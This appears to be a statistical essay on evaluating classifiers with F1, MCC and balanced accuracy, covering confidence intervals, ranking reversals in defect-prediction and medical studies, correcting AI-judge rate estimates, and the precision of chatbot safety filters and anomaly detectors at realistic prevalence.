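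F1 is calculated without true negatives, so a large test set can still give an imprecise score. Lam and colleagues tested a language model on 833 posts from a software forum, 87 of which made suggestions. The model found 77 of these and wrongly flagged 44 others, for an F1 of 0.740 and an interval from 0.669 to 0.801. Adding thousands of true negatives would not have narrowed the interval. Lovell and colleagues warn that this uncertainty can easily be larger than the differences between classifiers.

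Macro F1 is harder to estimate because each rare class adds its own uncertainty. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a test of 25 cases in which two of the three classes each made up a tenth of the population. Their 95% intervals for macro F1 contained the true value only 79% of the time. André, Heitz and colleagues (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026) found that, across 24 tasks, reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and more for macro averages than for micro averages.

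### Reporting the uncertainty

Anglin (2026) informally searched for articles that evaluate language models with precision, recall or F1, and found that fewer than half gave an interval or a standard error for their scores (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*).

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for F1 is the bootstrap. The analyst draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, calculates F1, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method works well for large test sets, but the interval is often too narrow for small ones. If a classifier finds all 10 positives in a test set and raises no false alarms, every resample that contains a positive has an F1 of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. The Wilson method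 gives 0.84 to 1.

Anglin repairs the bootstrap by adding one or two imaginary cases to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a Bayesian method that also adds one to each count. It then draws a few thousand sets of plausible proportions for the four cells, calculates F1 for each set, and takes the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. In their simulations with up to 100 cases, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals did so too rarely. The added cases slightly lower the estimate when F1 is high. With 30 positives, they move it from 0.80 to about 0.78, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

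Analysts who bootstrap macro F1 also need a rule for classes that are missing from a resample. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* gives a missing class an F1 of 0, whereas *RespCCT and FreqCCT* leaves it out of the average. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* adds a tiny constant to the denominators when necessary, which has the same effect as scoring 0. The choice matters because a class with three cases is missing from about 5% of resamples. The lower end of a 95% interval depends on the lowest 2.5%, so if a missing class scores 0, it may determine where the interval starts.

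When two classifiers are compared on the same test set, scoring both on each resample and reporting an interval for the difference is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because both classifiers face the same hard cases. The resamples should also keep related cases together, since thirty positives from five patients give less information about new patients than thirty positives from thirty patients. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* does this by drawing whole patients with all their days of data.

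The plus-or-minus figure after an F1 score can measure different kinds of variation. The paper on seizure letters trains each model four times and reports the standard deviation across those runs, which shows how much chance in training affects the score. *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation* gives an interval over 15 folds and warns that it isn't a confidence interval for an outside population. Neither figure measures how much F1 would change with a new sample of test cases, so a model can have a tiny standard deviation across training runs and still have a very uncertain F1.

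## How often the choice of measure changes which classifier wins

Two measures based on different principles can still give the same classifier the top score almost every time. Most of the evidence on how often F1 and MCC rank real classifiers differently comes from software defect prediction, where a few dozen papers report both scores for the same classifiers.

### Reversals in defect prediction

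Yao and Shepperd found eight such papers for a 2020 review and compared every pair of classifiers that a paper had tested on the same dataset. In 927 of 4,017 pairs, or 23%, the classifier with the higher F1 had the lower MCC. In *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (2021), they widened the search to 38 papers and found reversals in 2,737 of 12,471 pairs, or 21.95%.

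The second figure is less precise than it looks. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 21.9% to 22.0%, but the usual calculation for that many independent pairs gives about 21.2% to 22.7%. The pairs also aren't independent, because a paper that tests ten classifiers on one dataset contributes 45 pairs, and a single unusual score affects nine of them. Four of the 38 papers supply about half of all the pairs. Both reviews also had to leave out papers that don't report MCC, and those papers may differ from the ones included.

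The reviews agree closely on when reversals happen. These are the shares of pairs that reversed, with the pairs sorted by the size of the gap in F1:

| Gap in F1 | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 34% | 33% |
| Middle third | 21% | 21% |
| Largest third | 14% | 11% |

The 2020 paper reports an odds ratio of 4.36 between the smallest and largest thirds, but its counts give 3.19. The 2021 paper's figure of 4.11 matches its counts. That paper also says that a result with a small F1 gap is as likely as not to point in the wrong direction, which confuses odds with probability. Odds of 0.5 mean one reversal for every two agreements, so a third of the pairs are reversed.

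In the 2021 review, a third of the F1 gaps are below 0.031. Many of these would probably disappear or reverse with a new sample of test cases, since even with 300 positives, an F1 of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. Yao and Shepperd reply that most of the papers use significance tests, and that in their simulation such a test could detect a gap of less than 0.01. But the simulation seems to treat the 911 components of a typical dataset as 911 separate measurements of F1, when testing a classifier on all 911 gives only one measurement. With ten repetitions of the experiment and the same spread, a gap would have to be about 0.03 to be significant.

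Only 426 of the 2,737 reversals involve near-ties, with F1 gaps below 0.01. Even among the pairs with the largest gaps, about one in nine reverses.

### Whether the reversed results are wrong

Both reviews treat the reversed results as errors. The 2020 paper concludes that almost a quarter of published results based on F1 are likely to be incorrect. This follows only if the classifier with the higher MCC is always the better one.

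If one classifier finds more defective components than another and raises fewer false alarms, it wins on both measures. A reversal therefore needs a trade, in which one classifier finds more defects and also raises more false alarms. (Published scores are often averages over folds, so the averaging could cause some reversals too.) Here is an invented example with 1,000 components, 150 of them defective:

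| Classifier | Defective components found | False alarms | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Lenient | 90 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The lenient classifier finds 30 more defective components than the strict one but raises 80 more false alarms, about 2.7 for each extra defective component. A team willing to check three sound components to catch one more defective one should choose the lenient classifier, which has the higher F1. If the team would check only two, it should choose the strict classifier, which has the higher MCC.

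The 2021 paper explicitly assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad. But if they were, the best classifier would be the one with the fewest errors, and so the highest accuracy. MCC doesn't always pick that one either, and it gave different scores to three classifiers that each made 60 errors. So the 22% is how often the two measures disagree. Any two measures that weigh misses and false alarms differently will sometimes disagree, most often about classifiers that are nearly tied.

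If the winner in a fifth of comparisons depends on an unstated choice about how to weigh errors, a reader who weighs them differently can't rely on the published result.

### When the two measures have to agree

In their first review, Yao and Shepperd found little relation between how common defects were in a dataset and its share of reversals, although they had expected F1 to cause the most trouble when defects were rare. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match, was 0.24 across 112 datasets. Reversals were slightly more common where about half the components were defective.

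That direction surprised them, but it follows mathematically. In *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, Lavazza and Morasca (2022) worked out the range of MCC values a classifier can have, given its F1 and the prevalence. When 5% of components are defective, an F1 of 0.50 means an MCC between 0.47 and 0.57, and an F1 of 0.60 means one between 0.58 and 0.65. These ranges don't overlap, so the classifier with the higher F1 must also have the higher MCC. When half the components are defective, a classifier with an F1 of 0.40 can have any MCC from −0.58 to 0.38.

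Their formula also gives the F1 that a second classifier needs before MCC is certain to prefer it to the first:

| Prevalence | First classifier has an F1 of 0.40 | First classifier has an F1 of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 13.5% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The middle row uses the median prevalence in the 2020 review. At an F1 of 0.40, typical of the papers in both reviews, a gap of 0.15 would guarantee that the classifier with the higher F1 also has the higher MCC, but the median gap was about 0.06. Most published comparisons are therefore too close for F1 alone to show which classifier has the higher MCC. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the two classifiers flag very different numbers of components. If they flag the same number, F1 and MCC always rank them the same way.

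Lavazza and Morasca also computed MCC for published studies that had reported only other measures. In one of these, from 2012, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on a tenth of the components in each of six projects. A method called CoForest had the highest F1 in five projects, and they declared it the best. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, had the highest MCC in all six. The differences were sizeable. In version 3.0 of Eclipse, a programming tool, CoForest's F1 was 0.12 higher than that of Naive Bayes, but its MCC was 0.13 lower.

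The published scores and the prevalence of 62.8% are enough to work out roughly what each method did for every 1,000 components in Eclipse 3.0:

| Method | Defective components found (of 628) | False alarms | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoForest | 533 | 280 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Naive Bayes | 326 | 98 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Flag everything | 628 | 372 | 0.77 | 0 |

Lavazza and Morasca conclude that Naive Bayes was the only method with acceptable performance. Yet CoForest found 207 more defective components and raised 182 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for a team that considers a miss at least as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is clearly worse, checking every component is better still. Naive Bayes had the higher MCC because it was better at telling defective components from sound ones. CoForest had the higher F1 and would have suited most teams better than Naive Bayes, but most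 teams would have done better to check every component than to use either method.

Sometimes the published figures don't show whether a classifier beats chance. In 2020, Deng and colleagues reported F1 for a neural network on 11 projects. Lavazza and Morasca found that, for four of them, the F1 and the prevalence were compatible with an MCC below 0. For one project with an F1 of 0.519, MCC could have been anywhere from −0.48 to 0.39.

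### Colon cancer and other medical data

Chicco and Jurman supply a medical example in their 2020 paper. They trained five classifiers to recognise colon cancer from the activity of genes in tissue samples. The data came from 62 people, 40 of whom had cancer. The scores are averages over ten random splits of the data:

| Classifier | F1 | MCC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
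| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Radial support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

K-nearest neighbours, which labels each sample based on the most similar known samples, ranks first on F1 and third on MCC. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, ranks first on MCC and fourth on F1. Chicco and Jurman prefer gradient boosting because k-nearest neighbours wrongly flagged almost half of the healthy people.

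The experiment is too small to show that either classifier is better. Each test set held about a fifth of the data, or roughly 12 people, perhaps four of them healthy. At that size, an MCC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25. Even an average over ten separate groups would have a standard error of about 0.08, more than the 0.07 gap between the classifiers, and these ten test sets were drawn from the same 62 people. The paper omits the standard deviations to keep the table simple. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because gradient boosting was trained on 80% of the data, while k-nearest neighbours was trained on 60% and tuned by MCC on another 20%.

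If the averages are taken at face value, F1 probably picks the better classifier, k-nearest neighbours. Among these 62 people, it would find about 2.8 more cancers than gradient boosting and raise 3.7 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if a missed cancer is worse than about 1.3 false alarms, and few doctors would dispute that it is. If the two errors were equally bad, the classifiers would be nearly tied. By these rates, gradient boosting would make about one error fewer, but the average accuracies in the paper slightly favour k-nearest neighbours (0.80 against 0.78). If a missed cancer is worse than about 3.6 false alarms, treating everyone as a possible case is better than using k-nearest neighbours.

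In *Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics*, Lavazza and Morasca (2023) re-examined six medical papers, chosen because they reported enough scores to recover the confusion matrix. Accuracy, recall and precision, for example, usually determine the share of the test set in each of the four cells.

Only two of the six papers relied mainly on F1. One tried to detect breathing problems in newborns from the sound of their cries, and reported that adding melody and rhythm to the basic sound features improved F1 by 10.3%. In the recovered matrices, MCC rises only from 0.48 to 0.50, and the classifier with the highest MCC used rhythm without melody. The other paper searched patient records for spinal cord injuries, where about 16% of cases were positive, and the same method scored best on both F1 and MCC. The remaining papers mostly based their conclusions on accuracy. MCC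 confirmed the main result for some of them, including a kidney disease study and a comparison of tests for a stomach infection. Six papers chosen in this way can't show how common reversals are in medicine.

The recovered matrices also showed that some papers compared scores from tests with different shares of positives, a problem that changing the measure can't fix. One paper on detecting COVID-19 from coughs claimed to beat an earlier study that said it used the same dataset, but the share of positives was 89% in the newer paper's test and about 50% in the earlier one's. Lavazza and Morasca found that the earlier study's best classifier had a slightly higher MCC, but MCC also depends on prevalence, so this doesn't show which study had the better classifier. In a paper comparing 20 ways to detect pneumonia on X-rays, the recovered share of positives ranged from 44% to 73%. Those scores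 were averages over five folds, so the recovered shares are inexact, but Lavazza and Morasca consider the differences too large for that to explain.

### From pairs of classifiers to whole rankings

Papers usually rank more than two classifiers, so there are more chances of a reversal. *On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* (2022) reviewed 111 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that more than half used either a single measure or a set of measures that can be biased on imbalanced data. It then scored popular defect predictors on several measures. The rankings changed with the measure in 82% of cases when the Wilcoxon significance test decided which predictors differed, and in 85% when the A12 effect size did.

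These figures are much higher than 22% partly because they count changed rankings rather than reversed pairs. A ranking changes if even one pair swaps places. Five classifiers make ten pairs, and if each pair had an independent 22% chance of reversing, 92% of the rankings would change. Real pairs aren't independent, so the true share would be lower, but a modest rate of reversals is still enough to change most rankings. The 2022 paper also compared other measures besides F1 and MCC. A changed ranking can keep the same winner, so 82% is not the share of papers that would have recommended a different classifier.

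*An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023, which typically included five methods each. Of the 97 papers that tested classifiers, 61 used F1 and 17 used MCC. The audit did not rescore any results, and others would struggle to do so because only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code. Of the 83 papers that should have reported how much their scores varied between runs or folds, only 32 did, so for most papers a reader can't tell whether a reversal in ranking is larger than the noise.

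### Whether any measure predicts savings

None of these comparisons shows which classifier would have saved more money. Tunkel and Herbold came closest to testing that in *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021). They registered their plan in advance and used data on 398 releases of 38 Java projects.

Their costs come from a model that Herbold had published in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019). In the version they used, checking a file costs an amount proportional to its length, and checking always finds the defects. A predictor is then worth using only if it beats two simple policies:

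- It beats checking nothing if a defect costs more than checking L lines of code, where L is the number of lines in flagged files divided by the number of defects caught.
- It beats checking everything if a defect costs less than checking U lines, where U is the number of lines in unflagged files divided by the number of defects missed.

Suppose a release has 100,000 lines and 20 defects, and a predictor catches ten of them by flagging files with 20,000 lines in total. The lower limit L is then 2,000 and the upper limit U is 8,000, so the predictor saves money if a defect costs as much as checking between 2,000 and 8,000 lines. If it also flags one defect-free file of 30,000 lines, both limits become 5,000, and the predictor can no longer save money, whatever a defect costs. F1 would hardly change, because it counts the huge file as a single false positive.

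Tunkel and Herbold measured potential savings by the width of the range between L and U. They trained predictors on random samples from 265 of the releases, which gave 53,000 results. They then tried to predict the savings category of each result (none, medium, large or extra large) from 20 performance measures, including F1 and MCC, and ten properties of the data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, correctly classified at least 88% of the results in each category.

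The relationship between performance measures and savings did not hold when Tunkel and Herbold applied it to six published prediction methods, tested on new versions of a project or on entirely different projects. The random forest put 53% of the medium results in the large category and did poorly at recognising results with no savings. F1 also rose and fell with recall in the first experiment, but with precision in the second. Tunkel and Herbold conclude that performance measures are not suitable indicators of savings, mainly because a few very large files account for much of the cost.

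The study has two important limits. It uses file length to estimate the work of checking, so its costs are modelled rather than measured. It also tests whether the scores predict how much a classifier could save across many projects, which is harder than choosing the cheaper of two classifiers on the same release. F1 or MCC could fail to predict those savings and still do reasonably well at choosing between two classifiers.

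Across its six methods, the median share of cases in which no saving was possible at any price was 46%, ranging from 37% for the best method to 68% for the worst. For many of these projects, finding out whether to use a classifier at all matters more than choosing the best one.

The dataset behind this study records the length of each file and which files each defect affected, so researchers could use it to compare F1 and MCC more directly. For pairs of classifiers on the same release, they could calculate each classifier's total cost at a range of prices for a missed defect, then count how often each measure gives the cheaper classifier the better score. This would replace the assumption that MCC is right with an explicit price, although the costs would still come from a model.

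Settling the matter would require measuring the classifiers' costs in use. Development teams could choose pairs of classifiers that F1 and MCC rank in opposite orders, then randomly assign the two in each pair to different releases. They would record the hours spent on flagged files and the cost of every defect that surfaced later. They would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged files, because otherwise they would count files with undiscovered defects as correct rejections.

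## AI judges, safety filters and anomaly detectors

Researchers usually test defect predictors on files from real projects, where defects are about as common as they will be in use. Tests of AI tools often don't match real use in this way. For example, developers of chatbot safety filters tend to test them on collections in which about half the messages are harmful, although harmful messages are much rarer in ordinary use. Precision and F1 are therefore far higher in these tests than in practice.

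### Estimating a rate with an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that labels the output of other models. For example, a company may want to know how often its new model gives dangerous advice. People can't read every answer, so a judge labels them and the company reports the share flagged as dangerous. The company uses only this rate, usually to compare the model with another one, and nobody acts on the individual flags.

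Let x be the true share of bad answers. The judge flags a share R of the bad answers (its recall) and a share FPR of the good ones, so

flagged share = R × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x,

where J is informedness, or R − FPR. Take a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which gives a J of 0.85. If one model gives bad answers 2% of the time and another 4%, the judge flags 6.7% and 8.4%. The second model is twice as bad but looks only a quarter worse, because most of the flags are false alarms.

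Solving the equation for x gives the correction:

x = (flagged share − FPR)/J.

For the first model this is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges, with confidence intervals.

The correction needs both error rates, which people have to estimate by labelling a sample of answers. When bad answers are rare, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. Suppose the sample contains 200 good answers and the judge happens to flag 8 instead of the expected 10. The estimated false positive rate is 0.04, and the corrected rate for the first model becomes 3.1% instead of 2%.

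*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Its classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 0.032. The formula gives a negative estimate if the classifier flags a smaller share than that of the full set, and the study replaced any negative estimate with zero. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 1% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty well, because both error rates were allowed to vary in the calculation.

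Low recall causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, which left nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a flagged share near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is a little too strong if the recall is known, because a judge with a recall of 0.2 would be unlikely to flag none of 1,000 independent cases if more than about 1.5% of them were bad. The study couldn't set such a limit, however, because it had measured recall for patterns of failure rather than single turns of conversation.

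### Choosing a judge

When two models are compared, the false positive rate cancels out:

difference in flagged shares = J × true difference.

A judge with a higher J therefore shrinks the difference less. *Balanced Accuracy*, a December 2025 paper by researchers mostly at Meta, argues from this that people should choose judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as J. It gives two examples, each with two judges and 1,000 labelled answers:

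| Share of bad answers | Judge | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | A | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 8.3% | B | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20% | A | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 20% | B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The paper calls judge A the right choice both times. In the first example F1 and accuracy prefer B, and in the second accuracy does. (The MCC column is not in the paper but follows from its counts.)

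The argument leaves out random noise. A higher J makes the difference between two models bigger, but a judge that flags more answers also makes it noisier. If q is the flagged share and n the number of answers from each model, the random error in q is √(q(1 − q)/n). The ratio that decides whether a small difference stands out is therefore

J/√(q(1 − q)),

which equals MCC divided by √(x(1 − x)). Since x is the same for both judges, the one with the higher MCC needs fewer answers to tell two similar models apart, provided that bad answers are about as common in the labelled set as in the comparison. At 20%, judge A needs about a third more answers than B, so balanced accuracy picks the less efficient judge. At 8.3% the two are practically tied.

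Balanced accuracy is easier to justify when there are many answers to judge. Random noise is then small, and the main danger is that the judge's error rates differ between models. If its false positive rate is slightly higher on one model, that model's corrected rate shifts by the difference divided by J, so a high J gives some protection.

The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with true rates of bad answers between 1% and 50%, and three judges with randomly chosen error rates. Each measure picked a judge on a labelled set, and the researchers checked how well that judge ordered the models:

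| Measure used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of model pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss from using F1 is nearly three times the loss from balanced accuracy, although the paper's text puts the extra error from accuracy or F1 at only 30–50%. Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when bad answers were very rare in the labelled set, and labelling more than one or two thousand answers brought little further gain. (The main text describes 800 labelled answers and 200 answers per model, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.)

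These results probably exaggerate the advantage of balanced accuracy. The simulation drew recall and the false positive rate independently between 0 and 1, so half of its judges flagged good answers more often than bad ones. This flaw always shows up in balanced accuracy and may not in F1, but few people would be choosing among judges that bad. The simulation also didn't include MCC, so it supports using balanced accuracy over F1 to choose a judge but doesn't show that balanced accuracy is the best choice.

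### When a judge treats models differently

*Balanced Accuracy* acknowledges that its argument assumes the judge has the same error rates for every model, and that judges may favour output from models related to them. Even a small difference in error rates can distort a comparison. Suppose two models both give bad answers 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those answers from each, but its false positive rate is 0.05 on the first model and 0.08 on the second. It flags 6.7% of the first model's answers and 9.6% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives estimates of 2% and 5.5%, so the second model appears almost three times as bad as the first when they are equally good.

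Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. Two older open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged which answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
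|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++ | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the mistake. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but dividing by such a small J made the interval too wide to be useful.

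PPI++ starts from the accuracy measured on a human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. The adjustment gets less weight as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. Here the PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) had compared the same methods and, Fiedler reports, found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

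The judge did better on mathematics questions, with a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003, yet the shared correction put Gemma 0.089 behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. Comparing J between models can therefore reveal a problem with a shared correction, but finding no clear difference doesn't rule one out.

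Someone comparing two models needs the corrected difference and its interval. The correction does not use F1. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's recall, specificity and J with the result, as well as how much J differs between the models.

### Safety filters and the tests behind their scores

Precision matters when someone acts on each flag. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check whether the references in a scientific paper exist. If 2% of references are fabricated, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4%, so an editor would look up about 25 flagged references to find one fabrication. Other models caught at least 89% of fabrications but had even lower precision.

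Safety filters, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers, face the same difficulty. Their developers mostly report F1. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", though it also reports both error rates. *Poly-Guard* (2025) adds recall and the false positive rate to F1. It leaves out the PR AUC because many commercial filters return a verdict but no score.

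The usual test sets contain a large share of harmful items. Most of the counts below come from Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, and those for ToxicChat from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*:

| Test set | Items | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, requests | 239 | 100% |
| BeaverTails, responses | 3,021 | 57% |
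| Aegis v2, requests | 1,964 | 54% |
| WildGuardTest, requests | 1,699 | 44% |
| OpenAI Moderation, requests | 1,680 | 31% |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 1,709 | 17% |
| ToxicChat, real user requests | 5,083 | about 7% |

ToxicChat, which consists of messages that people sent to a public chatbot, has the lowest share.

A test set with only harmful items can't reveal false alarms. Precision is always 1 on such a set, so F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, and a filter that flags everything scores 100%. SimpleSafetyTests, which *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) describes as 100 prompts on highly harmful topics, seems to be such a set. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the filter ShieldGemma-9B an F1 of 83.7% on it, which is what a filter would score if it missed 28 of 100 harmful prompts.

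The report's average for its own smallest filter, 88.1% on English requests, includes both SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. The average is also inflated because it uses the better result from Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing how the traffic would be labelled. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 84.7%.

### Precision to expect in use

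Iris Content Guard, the filter that Ovalle and colleagues built, has an F1 of 0.888 on requests and 0.890 on responses in their own test, where 46% of requests and 24% of responses are harmful. LR-Guard, the filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), has an F1 of 0.953 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. The published scores and counts are enough to recover each filter's recall, and the formula for precision then shows what would happen at a lower prevalence:

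| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are harmful | Precision if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, requests | 0.906 | 0.116 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Iris, responses | 0.949 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| LR-Guard | 0.955 | 0.040 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

These forecasts are probably too pessimistic, because the safe items in both tests are harder than ordinary messages. XSTest includes harmless prompts such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included harmless but borderline requests. A filter that flags 4% of such prompts should flag a smaller share of ordinary requests, such as those for recipes. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

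Real traffic gives firmer evidence. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen messages from Polish users of language models. People then checked every message that at least one filter had flagged. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

| Filter | Messages flagged | Really harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 78% |
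| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 8% |

An earlier version of Bielik Guard found 74 harmful messages, so at least 2.5% of the traffic was harmful by that filter's definition. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which had an average F1 of 88.1% in English, raised about eight false alarms for each harmful message it found.

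The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the language changed too, and the people checking each filter's flags applied that filter's own definition of harm. Wróbel and colleagues also built the winning filter. Nobody labelled the messages that no filter had flagged, so recall is unknown, and a filter could have achieved high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases. Estimating recall would have meant labelling a large random sample of the unflagged messages.

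### How a threshold can reverse the ranking

The published F1 scores also depend on thresholds that suit the test set rather than real traffic. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one of the filters that Ovalle and colleagues tested against their own, has a much lower F1 on requests than Iris. At a prevalence of 1% the order would reverse:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 if 1% are harmful |
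|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, usual threshold | 0.906 | 0.116 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.654 | 0.048 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Iris, stricter threshold | 0.786 | 0.050 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

A stricter threshold puts Iris ahead again but lowers its F1 on the test set, so someone tuning Iris for F1 there would have rejected that threshold.

Ovalle and colleagues therefore also compare filters by the share of harmful items each one catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a filter, has nearly the same F1 as Iris on requests (0.885 against 0.888). Under the 5% limit, however, it catches only 47% of harmful requests, while Iris catches 79%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also discards many correct flags.

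Recall at a fixed false positive rate is much closer to what an operator needs, but 5% is a loose limit. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, it allows 50,000 false alarms. If 1% of messages are harmful, the false positive rate must be below about 1% for at least half the flags to be correct.

Small tests can't establish rates that low. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons that caught 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, with no false positives. It labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, which implies that about 73% of them concerned nuclear weapons. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless, and a classifier with a false positive rate of 2.7% would still label all 108 correctly about one time in twenty. If one in 10,000 real conversations concerned nuclear weapons,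 even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

Conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are also extremely rare, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, so an operator can learn almost nothing about the number of false alarms from an F1 score on a balanced test. The operator needs to measure precision on real traffic, and recall when the number of flags is limited to what reviewers can handle.

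### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector looks for unusual events, such as a fault in a water plant or a scratch on a factory part. Anomalies are rare in practice, but not always in the tests. In their July 2026 study of F1, MCC, ROC AUC and PR AUC, Hermary and colleagues list the share of anomalies in common datasets. The last two columns, calculated from those shares, give the F1 for flagging everything and for a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05:

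| Dataset | Anomalies | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, time series | 0.19% | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| MVTec, pixels | 3.33% | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| WaDi, water distribution | 5.77% | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| SWaT, water treatment | 12.14% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| PSM, computer servers | 27.76% | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| MVTec, whole images | 72.93% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.945 |

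Researchers turn CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, into an anomaly test by treating one category as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Most test images are then anomalies, so a good detector gets a slightly lower F1 score than a rule that flags every image. In MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products, most test images show a defect, but the defects cover few pixels. F1 scores for finding defective products therefore aren't comparable with F1 scores for outlining the defects, even on the same photographs.

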